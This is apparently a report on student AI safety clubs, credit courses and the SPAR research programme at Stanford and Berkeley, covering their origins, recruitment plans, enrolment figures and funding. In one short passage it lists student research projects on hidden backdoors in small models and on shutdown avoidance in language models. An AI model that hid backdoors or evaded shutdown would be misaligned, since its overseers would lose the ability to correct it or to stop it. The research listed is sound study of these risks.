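# Student AI safety groups and courses at Berkeley and Stanford

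## What the groups and courses are, and how they began

Since 2022, students at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley have run clubs to bring undergraduates into AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Stanford's club is Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) and Berkeley's is the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). Reading groups, courses for university credit and supervised research programmes have developed around both. Students run some of these, professors run others, and outside nonprofits now run a few, but many of the same people are involved in all of them.

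People on the same campus use the same terms differently. The student groups mostly take AI safety to mean preventing catastrophic harm from very capable systems. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, a faculty research centre, uses the term in a broader engineering sense, and its course list includes robot autonomy, feedback control and navigation for autonomous systems. AI alignment usually means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The student organiser Gabriel Mukobi broadened the term to include AI governance and strategy in *The Tree of Life*, his 2022 founding plan for the Stanford club. He wanted a name that would distinguish the club's focus on catastrophic risk from the Center's work.

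An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Stephen Luby, a Stanford epidemiologist who teaches the subject, said that, short of extinction, this would mean people losing all their science and art with no hope of recovery. By that standard, COVID-19, which had just emptied the campus, was not an existential risk.

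Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Many of them prioritize AI risk. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of the student club Stanford Effective Altruism, saw work to prevent extinction as a natural extension of the movement's thinking, because people who want the future to go well will want to avert catastrophes that could end it.

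The clubs exist for field-building, which means enlarging a research field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people. Part of Stanford AI Alignment's stated mission is to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety". BASIS (2023) wrote more specifically, in a report on its first research programme, that groups like it exist largely to produce "counterfactual" researchers, people who would not have entered the field otherwise. It is much harder to show that a group has produced such researchers than to show that students attended.

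### What a student might join

A club is the least formal arrangement. Students run it, and members get company, introductions and advice through dinners with visiting speakers, weekend retreats and one-to-one conversations about careers. In spring 2023 the two clubs held a joint retreat in Berkeley, where AI safety researchers gave talks and took questions.

Students in a reading group commit to taking part regularly. A student facilitator leads a small group through a published reading list, very often AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that many university groups have used. For planning, Mukobi assumed that each group would have eight students and take about two hours of an organiser's time a week. Members learn the main arguments and can find out whether the work appeals to them without spending much time.

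Some of the courses carry university credit. At Berkeley, students can teach a course for credit under a faculty sponsor, an arrangement known as a DeCal, and BASIS has taught AI safety that way. Stanford has had a student-led seminar for credit as well as regular courses taught by university teachers, which require more work. Stanford University's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), a syllabus for first-year students, set two discussion sections a week for four units. Students in the computer science department's Introduction to AI Safety take weekly quizzes and submit a final project worth a third of the grade (Stanford University, 2025).

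In a mentored research programme, a working researcher proposes a project, chooses students and supervises them. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time programme of this kind. Participants get research experience and sometimes a publication, and those in the first Berkeley round could also earn research credit through Stuart Russell, the club's faculty adviser. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which began in collaboration with a Stanford initiative, is closer to a job. MATS (2026) offered ten weeks of research with a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing and meals.

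These categories overlap. Berkeley AI Risk, a community that the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wes Holliday organise, is easy to confuse with the student club and has its own reading group. For the spring 2026 group, Berkeley AI Risk's *AI Interpretability* (2026) offered a limited number of participants two units of credit for regular attendance and a group project, so some students could take a reading group run by professors as a course.

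The clubs also deliberately link their activities. BASIS called the introductory readings the top of a "funnel" and intended SPAR for people who wanted to go further. Applicants accepted to SPAR had to enrol in the club's DeCal unless they already had a comparable grounding in AI safety.

### From a class on extinction to two student clubs

The main dates are these:

- 2018 to spring 2019: Luby and Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, developed Preventing Human Extinction and taught it for the first time.
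- May 2020: Stanford launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a programme of student education and research, with Luby and Edwards as its leaders.
- Spring 2022: The organisers of Stanford Effective Altruism split off SAIA.
- Autumn 2022: BASIS started its first reading group, and SAIA offered its student-led seminar for credit.
- Spring 2023: BASIS ran SPAR at Berkeley, with 12 researchers and 38 participants.
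- By autumn 2024: Stanford's computer science department had a regular course, CS120, Introduction to AI Safety.
- 2025: Kairos, a nonprofit that dates from 2024 and runs SPAR, took over the funding of student organisers.

The history begins with a class that two professors, Luby and Edwards, taught on climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Luby wrote to Edwards in the summer of 2017 to propose it, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). By its second year the class had about 100 students, and Stanford News (2020) profiled a first-year who counted it among his most important classes. Edwards had expected students to worry about AI's use in surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about the possibility that AI could become as smart as humans and destroy them, he told The Washington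 Post for an investigation that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023.

SERI grew out of the class, but effective altruists were involved from the beginning. The founding partners were three Stanford programmes and the local EA community. Luby remembered, a little vaguely, that someone from effective altruism had approached the two teachers, and that Open Philanthropy had approached him. Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since late 2025, is the largest funder of these efforts. SERI's first project was a summer of student research with stipends of $7,500, and climate change was the most common subject among the proposals. The focus has since shifted towards AI. In April 2026, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page listed four courses by SERI's own professors and postdocs, three of them about AI.

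The same drift had caused friction inside Stanford Effective Altruism. Over the 2021-22 academic year its organisers put on more and more AI events, including retreats and a reading group. According to Mukobi, AI speakers attracted students the organisers had never met, including some who had looked at the introductory EA programme and decided against it. He also wrote that some existing members felt the club had no room left for other causes. A separate group dealt with both problems, since Stanford EA could go back to comparing causes while SAIA recruited people without asking them to take an interest in effective altruism. Mukobi's plan for this recruitment was ambitious, and in June 2023 he added a note that SAIA's first year had diverged from it significantly.

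Berkeley's club, BASIS, took the name SPAR and much of the material behind it from a programme that Stanford's club, SAIA, had already run. Stanford seems to have had more student organising in 2022, although Mukobi thought it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger professors were doing alignment research. Berkeley could add researchers, and the supervisors in the first round included people from the university, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory.

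The regular Stanford course is also linked to the extinction class. Its creator, Max Lamparth, held a postdoctoral fellowship partly at SERI, and Stanford University's *Max Lamparth* page names Luby and Edwards among his advisers. In July 2023 Edwards said he was looking forward to an alignment class that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach the following term. He stressed that neither students nor outside experts would teach it, and that it "will be a regular Stanford class." Stanford University (2024) lists Lamparth as giving most of the lectures in autumn 2024, and the department's preliminary *Course Schedule* (2025) lists him as teaching the course again a year later.

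### The groups and courses in 2026-27

The two clubs' online profiles don't show what they are running in 2026-27. In June 2026, SAIA's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, gave its mission but no upcoming events. In March, the Berkeley club's profile, under the variant name Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, mentioned a DeCal and a research programme without dates. The most recent Berkeley programme with a firm date is a policy fellowship from autumn 2025, for which BASIS adapted a syllabus from Harvard's student group. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) offered five student research projects. Both clubs have probably carried on in some form, since a neglected web profile is weak evidence that a student society has closed, but the reading groups and courses of 2023 may not all still be available.

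The status of CS120 is also unclear. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* for 2026 lists it as an autumn course under Lamparth, but the course website still showed the 2025 timetable in late November 2026, and the Center's online course list omitted CS120 in October. Lamparth's biography refers to his fellowship in the past tense and calls him an affiliate, which might explain a gap. SERI's course page lists him as teaching an Introduction to AI Safety in the spring, under another course number, and a course on AI governance in the winter. The page still lists Preventing Human Extinction as a spring course.

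Outside support is easier to confirm. Pathfinder (2026), the Kairos fellowship that offers mentorship and funding to people who organise university groups, took applications for the autumn until July 28. MATS scheduled its first autumn cohort for September 28 to December 4.

Stanford students also no longer need the club to hear the argument. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, described a November talk by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the technology's risks. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI sponsored the talk, about 200 people came, and the chair of the computer science department asked a question from the audience. Coxon told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at the leading AI companies before AI began improving itself and the remaining questions became political.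 If he is right, first-years whom a club prepares for research careers will probably start those careers after that year has passed.

### Who wrote the record

Most of what is known about these groups comes from people with a stake in them. Organisers wrote the founding plans, which are better evidence of their intentions than of what happened. Mukobi called his own estimates of student numbers "rough, untested, and probably high". Organisers also wrote the programme reports, often with the next round in mind. BASIS, for example, asked researchers to supervise projects in the same post that described the first ones. This makes the post's general enthusiasm less reliable and its admissions more credible, including that most of the work fell on one person and that the organisers could not easily tell which projects were going off track. Surveys of former participants run by a programme or its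 funder are similarly biased, because people who stayed in the field are easier to reach and have more reason to reply.

Syllabuses, which come from the teachers, are reliable evidence of what was assigned, but not of which students did the reading or changed their plans because of it. Grant records are reliable evidence of who received money, but funders write the descriptions, sometimes with the recipient's help. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Stanford staff had reviewed its page about a grant to Luby and Edwards before publication. Good Ventures, a foundation that records grants made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, describes BASIS in a single sentence as a student-run organisation for AI safety education, research and policy.

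Journalists are somewhat independent of the groups, but they have their own leanings. Campus coverage in 2020 was warm and relied heavily on the founders and their students. The Washington Post investigation was much more sceptical. Its reporter wrote of wealthy philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students", but also interviewed Mukobi and Edwards at length and reported details that the organisers' own accounts leave out. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the student-run Stanford Review, was openly hostile to effective altruism and treated shared employers, donors and forum accounts as signs of a coordinated campaign. These ties are worth knowing about, but in a field this small they would exist even without one.

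The remaining source is personal testimony, mostly posts on the movement's own forums. These posts can reveal pressures and disappointments that no programme report would mention. But the writers are self-selected, and a student who lost interest after two meetings has little reason to post.

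## How Stanford's group planned to recruit, and what it did

Gabriel Mukobi posted *The Tree of Life* in the summer of 2022, before Stanford AI Alignment began its first full year. He wanted advice from people who had run similar groups, and he invited organisers elsewhere to copy any of the plan. Mukobi said he was moderately confident in it, and he credited much of the design to two other student organisers, Michael Chen of Effective Altruism at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies of the Harvard AI Safety Team. Only some of the plan had been properly tested, mostly the reading groups (at other universities) and the career advice and progress checks (at Stanford EA). Mukobi called most of the rest educated guesses.

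### Why the organisers wanted a second club

By spring 2022, Stanford EA's organisers had been running something close to an AI safety club within their group for a year. They invited AI speakers to the regular Monday dinners and held one and a half alignment retreats, by Mukobi's count. They also spent a weekend on ELK, a research problem about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, and held a "binge party" of videos by Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. That spring they added a reading group.

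Mailing-list notices about AI speakers had brought strangers to the dinners, and some members felt that AI was crowding out other causes. The organisers hoped that a split would help with both problems.

Mukobi also described core members who had read and argued enough to believe that AI was the most pressing problem in the world, but who did not feel they had the skills or opportunities to do anything about it. Stanford EA could persuade them but then had little to offer them, and a new name would not fix that. Much of the plan is meant to fill this gap.

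At first the organisers meant only to move the AI events into a separate group, but Mukobi wanted to build a community that would be far better than Stanford EA at bringing people into the field.

Students could now join an AI safety club without joining effective altruism, but SAIA and Stanford EA were never fully separate. Mukobi wrote in his Effective Altruism Forum profile that he was co-president of both and was starting SAIA "out of" Stanford EA. He was also on SERI's organising team. Under the plan, Stanford EA would send over anyone interested in AI who finished its introductory programme, and EA groups might take on some of the organisers' work. Mukobi hoped to make SAIA a child organisation of SERI, or even of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so that it would gain some of their reputation and connections. He got at least part of this, since SERI was sponsoring a student AI safety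 club by July 2023, according to the Washington Post investigation in the Anchorage Daily News.

### From a mailing list to a job

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree. Height stood for a student's time and commitment, and width for the number of students at each stage.

The group planned to recruit anyone at Stanford who might be good at AI safety work. Organisers would email university-wide lists and student societies for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, ask professors for a few minutes at the start of a class, and approach students who were already doing research. They would do this in roughly the first two weeks of term, before students had filled their timetables. In his draft invitation, Mukobi wrote that transformative AI could arrive within the students' lifetimes, that a lot of evidence pointed to a bad outcome by default, and that the field needed people from policy and social science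 as well as engineering. He promised free food and books and did not mention effective altruism.

Anyone who accepted would come to an introductory session of about an hour. The organisers would show either a 20-minute introduction by Miles or the first 23 minutes of a talk by the researcher Vael Gates. The cut-off was sensible because Gates covered the development of AI, artificial general intelligence and the alignment problem before preliminary research results. After a discussion and a few words about the kinds of work available, students who wanted more would leave their name and email address, and the organisers would later ask when they were free and which subjects they preferred.

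The funnel, which formed the roots of the tree, consisted mainly of reading groups. By default, everyone would read either the technical or the governance version of the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Mukobi wanted the groups to sort students as well as teach them. He expected a significant number to leave, mostly after finding that they did not want to work in AI safety, and he did not mind that. To keep promising students who felt out of place, got busy or forgot the reading, the organisers would send reminders a day or two before each meeting, group people with similar backgrounds, provide snacks and sometimes bring in an expert. They would also ask each reader to enter a question beside their name in a shared spreadsheet, where the rest of the group could see who had done the reading. Students who already knew the arguments could skip this stage.

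Students who finished, still cared and seemed promising to the organisers would become core members and enter the pipeline. From then on, the organisers would try to lose as few people as possible. Mukobi promised core members, "we are going to do everything we can to get you an impactful job". Each would pick a track, such as empirical research, governance or field-building, and work through a published career guide for it. They would also meet one to one with an organiser or a working professional, between once a week and once a month.

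Members would meet every week for a coworking session, where they would tell the group what they planned to get done and then work on it, probably with more free food. Stanford EA's existing workshops, retreats and guest evenings would move here and become invitation-only. Mukobi also wanted core members to produce something useful before they graduated, such as an experiment, a piece of policy research or a clear summary of someone else's theory.

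The branches were a network of alumni and professionals. The organisers' work would mostly stop once a member found a position, but Mukobi hoped former members would return as mentors and speakers and share job openings.

One commenter objected that even a well-suited student who missed the start of term might find no way to join later. Mukobi agreed that this would happen. He proposed offering latecomers one-to-one meetings and independent reading until the next group started, which would not be long because Stanford's quarters last ten weeks.

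### The organisers' hours

Mukobi would not have recommended the plan to a new community unless it had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. He very roughly calculated what one organiser could do in a week and multiplied it by four.

| Weekly task | Hours for one organiser | Students served by one | Students served by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead two reading groups of eight | 4 | 16 readers | 64 readers |
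| Hold five half-hour one-to-one meetings | 2.5 | 5 core members | 20 core members |
| Run one event | 3.5 | open to the group | open to the group |
| Total | 10 | 21 | 84 |

The calculation leaves out the work Mukobi expected to be most critical, which was filling the introductory session and setting up the groups before each term. But it is too cautious in assuming that the four organisers would run four events a week, probably more than the club needed. If they ran one between them, they would free 10.5 hours, enough for 21 more one-to-one meetings.

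Supporting core members limits growth more than running reading groups does, because reading group places come free after a term, while a core member might stay for years. If the organisers promoted 20 of their 64 readers at the end of the first quarter, they would fill every weekly meeting slot. At the same rate, they would have 60 core members after three quarters, less anyone who had left. If they met each member monthly instead, four organisers could see about 80 people in the time they had set aside. But half an hour a month is not much help for a student who lacks both skills and confidence, and Mukobi most wanted to help such students at this stage.

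The food and books were fairly cheap. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy gave one American organiser's budget as a typical example in a comment on Lizka's forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023). The budget was about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in total. It did not include pay for organisers, which Mukobi listed among the costs of his own plan.

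### The first year

Mukobi wrote to Stanford's student mailing lists in September 2022. According to the Anchorage Daily News, he advertised SAIA's student-led, for-credit seminar and offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He wrote that the world might be free of disease and poverty if people succeeded in giving AI systems human values, and that humanity could go extinct or be permanently disempowered if they failed. This pitch was more balanced than the draft, in which he said that things would probably go badly by default.

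Mukobi mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. The Post's reporter pointed out the omission. It was deliberate, or at least consistent, because he had also left effective altruism out of his draft invitation and had explained why in public. He thought some students who would be good at the work might dislike aspects of the movement. But he published that explanation on forums read mostly by people already in the movement, and a first-year who received an email about boba tea was unlikely to have seen it.

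Mukobi had an easier job recruiting in the spring. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Mukobi emailed the lists again to warn that progress in AI was eclipsing safety. He wrote that everyone was starting to notice the consequences, and he linked each word of that sentence to a recent article, post or video.

By then SAIA had started its second round of introductory and intermediate discussions, and by the summer 100 students had completed them. By Mukobi's arithmetic, four organisers could have taken 128 readers over two terms, so the club's reading groups seem to have come fairly close to the size he had in mind. The comparison is loose because the Post did not report how many students had started, how many organisers there were, or how the 100 divided between the introductory and intermediate levels. For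 scale, The Harvard Crimson reported in 2023 that the Harvard AI Safety Team, one of Mukobi's models, had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship.

The nearest thing to a retrospective from SAIA is a note Mukobi added to the plan on June 15, 2023. He wrote that the first academic year had been quite successful but had departed significantly from some of the plans. He didn't say which ones, and asked anyone who wanted to know more to write to him.

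Mukobi had planned to send almost everyone through a published curriculum, but SAIA wrote its own "Intro to AI Alignment" syllabus, which Gertler recommended to readers of the forum. He had also planned one round of reading followed by individual guidance, and the club added intermediate discussion groups. It also ran the supervised research programme from which Berkeley's students took the name SPAR. Mukobi had encouraged core members to do research, but his plan did not include a programme for it.

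SAIA had been giving away *Superintelligence* (2014), a standard text on the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It stopped after a decades-old racist message by Bostrom came to light in January 2023. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, regarded the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's.

Much less is known about what happened to students after the reading groups. Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) does not seem to have published its number of core members, the attendance at coworking sessions or the jobs that members found. Its forum profile still lists aims close to those of 2022: careers, a community at Stanford and research. So the plan remains the main source for the pipeline and the network, and it shows only what Mukobi intended. He proposed judging the club mainly by how many students it steered into AI safety who would not have gone there otherwise, and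 then by how effective they became. The 100 completions measure neither, because a student could finish the readings and then take a job in finance, or could have been heading for AI safety already.

### The assumptions behind the plan

Mukobi listed seven assumptions and acknowledged that someone who rejected them might plan differently:

1. The field is short of talented people, and adding more of them will improve the world.
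2. Universities have many students who would suit the work, in governance, security and operations as well as research.
3. Many of those students are not doing it simply because they have not yet come across it.
4. EA groups are not the best way to introduce them to it, because the work does not require an EA mindset.
5. Many students who care lack the skills, the confidence or a mentor, and fairly simple support can make a large difference to them.
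6. One-to-one meetings with someone already involved are an effective way to guide a career.
7. People get more done when they set specific goals in front of their peers.

The claims about mentoring and peer pressure are fairly ordinary, and Stanford EA had already tried both practices. Mukobi's case for mass recruitment depends much more on his claims about the talent shortage, awareness and effective altruism.

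Mukobi offered no figures for a shortage of talent, but he did answer people who thought the field needed a few exceptional researchers rather than many good ones. He argued that if ability is so uneven that a handful of people do most of the valuable work, a recruiter who reaches more students is more likely to reach one of them. He recognized that this works only if some exceptional people would not find the field on their own, which he thought especially likely outside technical research.

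A commenter doubted that awareness was the main bottleneck. The commenter argued that the harder step was going from interested to useful, and that student organisers close to that step would be giving up their own progress to recruit others. Mukobi replied that organisers learn by leading discussions and doing projects with members, and that recruiting is worth more early on, while direct work will matter more as powerful AI gets closer. He added that the most advanced students need not be the ones who organise.

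Another commenter proposed counting in quality-adjusted years of safety research. A student who spends a year organising starts a research career a year later, and so loses the last year of that career, when they would have had the most experience. That is a large loss if the student has exceptional promise, and recruiting probably won't make up for it. It may if the student is very able but not exceptional, particularly at a university like Stanford.

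Organisers can also benefit from running a group. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, an account from a city with few people working in AI safety, describes how organising first connected some of the students who wrote it to the wider field. According to his website, Mukobi went on to research technical AI governance, which includes ways to evaluate language models and prevent their misuse. He is only one case, though, and as a founder he is not a typical member.

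I'd be misreading the commenter to treat this as a dispute about whether the field needed people at all.

The disagreement was over which people were scarce, and the later evidence supports the commenter. *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*, a Yale Daily News article from autumn 2025, reported that Yale's AI safety fellowship had admitted 25 students out of far more applicants. Yet *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), a student's blog post about a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups hosted, still described a talent shortage in safety research. Both can be true if the field lacks trained people, and places to train them, more than it lacks interested undergraduates. Mukobi's own account of Stanford EA also supports this explanation, since it describes convinced members who had nowhere to go.

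He also expected that the field could absorb more people in four years, the usual length of an American degree. First-years who got his email in September 2022 would normally have graduated in 2026. By Coxon's estimate that November, the technically minded among them had about a year left to contribute, although Grayson reported that Coxon also called alignment the most pressing scientific area to study.

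The claim about awareness was most plausible when Mukobi made it. Strangers had come to dinner because of an email about AI, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. But coming to dinner is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career, and Mukobi himself expected many of those who learned about the field to decide against it. The situation also changed quickly. In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. From then on, students who stayed away were more likely to have heard of the subject.

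What recruiters tell students also affects who joins. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes organisers who began with a broad definition of AI safety, which included bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. Most of the members they attracted cared mainly about present-day risks. The organisers later concentrated on extreme risks and were unsure how well members had received the change. Mukobi avoided that confusion by mentioning catastrophe in his first message. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, from late 2022, the organisers at Harvard and MIT sought the most promising students with technical backgrounds, through advanced computer science and mathematics classes and networks of friends. Mukobi recruited more widely, which made more sense if the field needed people for policy and operations.

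Mukobi thought students did not have to share effective altruism's whole outlook, but he still wanted them to have a decent level of altruism and responsibility, partly so that the club would not end up training people to make AI more powerful. Stephen Luby, who taught the class on extinction, agreed at least that nobody had to accept effective altruism to have genuine concerns about AI.

Mukobi's own history is slight evidence for the other side, since he came to AI safety through effective altruism, though he might have got there without it. He cared about animal welfare when he first heard that AI might wipe out humanity, and he found the idea hard to believe. He joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 the progress of AI had made the warnings look prescient to him. A fair test would check whether students who came through Stanford EA were more likely to still be in the field some years later than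 students who answered a mailing-list email. SAIA does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Leaving effective altruism out of an email may have helped SAIA recruit, but it could not remove the association. In 2026 Wang cited an AI policy advocate's forum account, opened in 2015, and a 2016 talk at an EA conference as evidence of ties to the movement. A reporter using the same approach could connect SAIA to effective altruism within minutes, because SAIA's founding plan is on the same forum.

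The split was also supposed to let Stanford EA return to its other causes, but it is hard to tell whether it did. The club was still active in 2026 and was looking for new board members because earlier leaders had left for career opportunities. Its *Meet the Team* page lists AI safety research first among the fields alumni work in, before policy and global health, but most of the alumni entries below are unfilled templates that read "Alumni Name".

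## Berkeley's group and the research programmes that grew from the two campuses

BASIS started its first reading group in autumn 2022, and by about December its organisers were planning SPAR for the following semester. Gabriel Mukobi and Aaron Scher gave them the materials from Stanford's version, and BASIS also took ideas from a similar programme run by OxAI Safety Hub. In spring 2023, after only one semester of reading groups, BASIS taught the DeCal, held the joint retreat with Stanford's club and ran SPAR.

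### Why research came after reading

BASIS thought that university groups had a common first step, a reading group that used AI Safety Fundamentals, but no equally common second step. Technically strong students who finished the readings and wanted more had few obvious options. The organisers accepted that research was only one way to fill this gap, but they preferred it because many of the strongest students would rather do research than join another kind of programme. A project might also produce something useful, and it would give some indication of who could do this work for a living.

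They also believed that many researchers had project ideas ready to start but no team to carry them out. Other university groups had tried small research programmes but had mostly run short of mentors and organisers' time. BASIS hoped to ease both shortages by pooling applicants from several universities and having one team do the administration. It also hoped to recruit a wider range of mentors. MATS mostly used well-established researchers, but BASIS thought that graduate students and some MATS scholars could supervise undergraduates if they had a good idea and were willing to give guidance.

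The plan partly conflicts with the club's aim of producing counterfactual researchers. Most of the first projects required strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning, and successful applicants tended to have good research experience in machine learning. Many would probably have become researchers of some kind anyway. SPAR could still turn them towards safety, and BASIS made that easier by accepting people who knew little about the subject, provided they enrolled in the DeCal. But most of the Stanford members Mukobi had worried about, who accepted the arguments but lacked the skills, would not have qualified.

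### The first round at Berkeley

Technology clubs at Berkeley typically close their applications in late January, and BASIS set its deadline to match. It advertised SPAR in the first week of the semester and gave students about a week to apply, until January 25. The organisers later decided they had started too late. At another computer science club's social event, one of them met a few students who thought the programme sounded neat but had already made other commitments.

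Twelve researchers submitted projects. BASIS took applications from its own university and, on a separate form, from anyone else interested in AI safety.

| Applicants | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Total | 96 | 38 | 40% |

Mentors saw the Berkeley applications first, and the organisers acknowledged that this gave Berkeley students an advantage. If outsiders had got in at the same rate as Berkeley applicants, 31 would have been admitted instead of 21. It is hard to know how much of the gap came from the head start, because Berkeley applicants may have suited the projects better, and with fewer than 100 applicants the difference could also be chance. Even so, outsiders made up more than half of SPAR's first round.

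The mentors decided how many students to take and how to choose them, and many held interviews. Only three of SPAR's first twelve mentors came from UC Berkeley. Another three worked at FAR AI, a nonprofit research organisation, one worked at Redwood Research and one at Anthropic. BASIS listed the remaining four under SERI MATS, itself a training programme for new researchers that was barely a year old.

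Marius Hobbhahn proposed that students look for hidden backdoors in very small models, and Asa Cooper Stickland proposed studying how far language models know what they don't know. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered open-source software work, which was meant to teach research engineering and might never lead to a paper.

BASIS listed three public write-ups and said that the list was incomplete. Kellin Pelrine of FAR AI and a team wrote about using GPT-4 against misinformation, and a student research workshop at ACL 2023, a computational linguistics conference, accepted the write-up. Erik Jenner of UC Berkeley had proposed a literature review on abstractions of computations. His team published a comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions and related methods for testing whether an explanation of a neural network's inner workings is right. Leon Lang's team had planned to study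 reinforcement learning agents that evade shutdown, but wrote about shutdown avoidance in language models instead.

That is a respectable output for one semester of part-time work. It is weaker evidence about the students, because the mentors were first authors on the misinformation and abstraction papers and BASIS did not say who did what. The misinformation paper was the most successful by conventional academic standards, although misinformation is at the edge of what the club means by AI safety.

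One organiser had expected three to five projects and got about a dozen. The organisers had not thought through each stage of the application process and spent a lot of time relaying emails between applicants and mentors. One person ended up doing most of the work because the messages were urgent and nobody had delegated it.

BASIS largely left the projects alone once they had started, while the organisers of Oxford's programme took a more active part in assigning tasks. The Berkeley approach took far less time, but it is also why the organisers had trouble spotting failing projects. BASIS did not report how many projects went wrong, or how many of the 38 participants finished. It said that combining SPAR with the DeCal had made club members much stronger technically. That may be true, but BASIS offered no measurements, and the mentors had tended to choose people with research experience.

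They had no money for the round either, so they could not immediately reimburse participants for computing costs. They hadn't applied for funding because there was little time and they had heard that similar student programmes had failed to get any. The club did receive support at some point, since Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant to the university for BASIS.

### How SPAR left the campuses

In autumn 2023, student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR. In *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, Sett invited students from around the world and reported 18 projects in the first wave, most of them in alignment research. The organisers wanted more governance and engineering projects in the second wave. They had two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford teaches in quarters. The same three groups ran the next round, apparently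 in spring 2024, with the same arrangement.

In October 2024, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* that Kairos would take over SPAR, then on its fifth round, along with a scheme that mentored the organisers of university groups. Kairos ran its first SPAR round in spring 2025, with 46 projects. The autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 participants in 55 countries, according to Kairos; the organisers had expected a little over 200 participants. For spring 2026, SPAR advertised more than 130 projects.

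| Round | Organisers | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | BASIS | about 12 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023 | Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford | 18 in the first wave | – |
| Spring 2025 | Kairos | 46 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | Kairos | 80 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | Kairos | more than 130 | – |
| Latest round, apparently autumn 2026 | Kairos | – | well over 500 expected |

Teams have stayed about the same size, with between three and four students per project in both spring 2023 and autumn 2025. SPAR grew because Kairos found more mentors, and SPAR said it had not changed its admission bar for mentors between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

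Applications have grown faster than places. Kairos reported 6,000 for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It thought many of the additional ones were weaker, although the number of good ones had risen too. If each application came from a different person, about one applicant in twelve would get a place, compared with two in five at Berkeley in 2023. The odds could be considerably better, because people can apply to several projects and Kairos didn't say whether it counted applicants or applications.

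Applicants' chances also depend on which projects they apply to. In autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project attracted 249 applications and the least popular five. SPAR encourages people to apply widely. Of those who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. These rates rise more slowly than they would if every application had the same independent chance of success. In that case, 13% for one or two applications would imply roughly 30% for three to five and more than 50% for six to ten. Perhaps people apply first to the projects that suit them best, or the same weaknesses put off several mentors.

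SPAR has also become easier to enter because its organisers no longer expect research experience on every project. They say that many successful participants had none. It therefore suits the convinced but unskilled students in Mukobi's plan better than the first Berkeley round did, though these students now compete with graduate students and mid-career professionals for places.

Two weaknesses that BASIS named in 2023, supervision and computing costs, were still problems in 2026. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026, just before the largest round to that date, and had deliberately built programmes in which each additional participant cost little. Later that year, with a large new grant, it decided to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors and to follow up participants more closely. It also decided to put less effort into keeping computing costs down.

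The outputs are harder to compare. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants as co-authors, and some of the work has been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. That would be a clear improvement on three known write-ups from about a dozen projects, but SPAR gives no count, and teams can post preprints without anyone else's approval.

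One reader of Kairos's announcement feared that the organisation was expanding in too many new directions at once. Another asked how it would ensure that the people it trained did not help AI companies move faster. An organiser of a university group replied that safety research is so neglected that a programme would be worthwhile even if it accidentally trained one capabilities researcher, someone who makes AI systems more powerful, for every safety researcher.

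The questioner was not persuaded and offered an example. If AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and plenty of people want the capabilities jobs because they pay well, then the supply of safety researchers would limit progress. Training more of them could speed up AI development even if none of them moved to capabilities work. This argument depends on how much companies need safety work before they can build or release stronger systems, which nobody in the exchange tried to establish. The objection applies less to policy work, and about 45 of SPAR's spring 2026 projects were in policy and governance.

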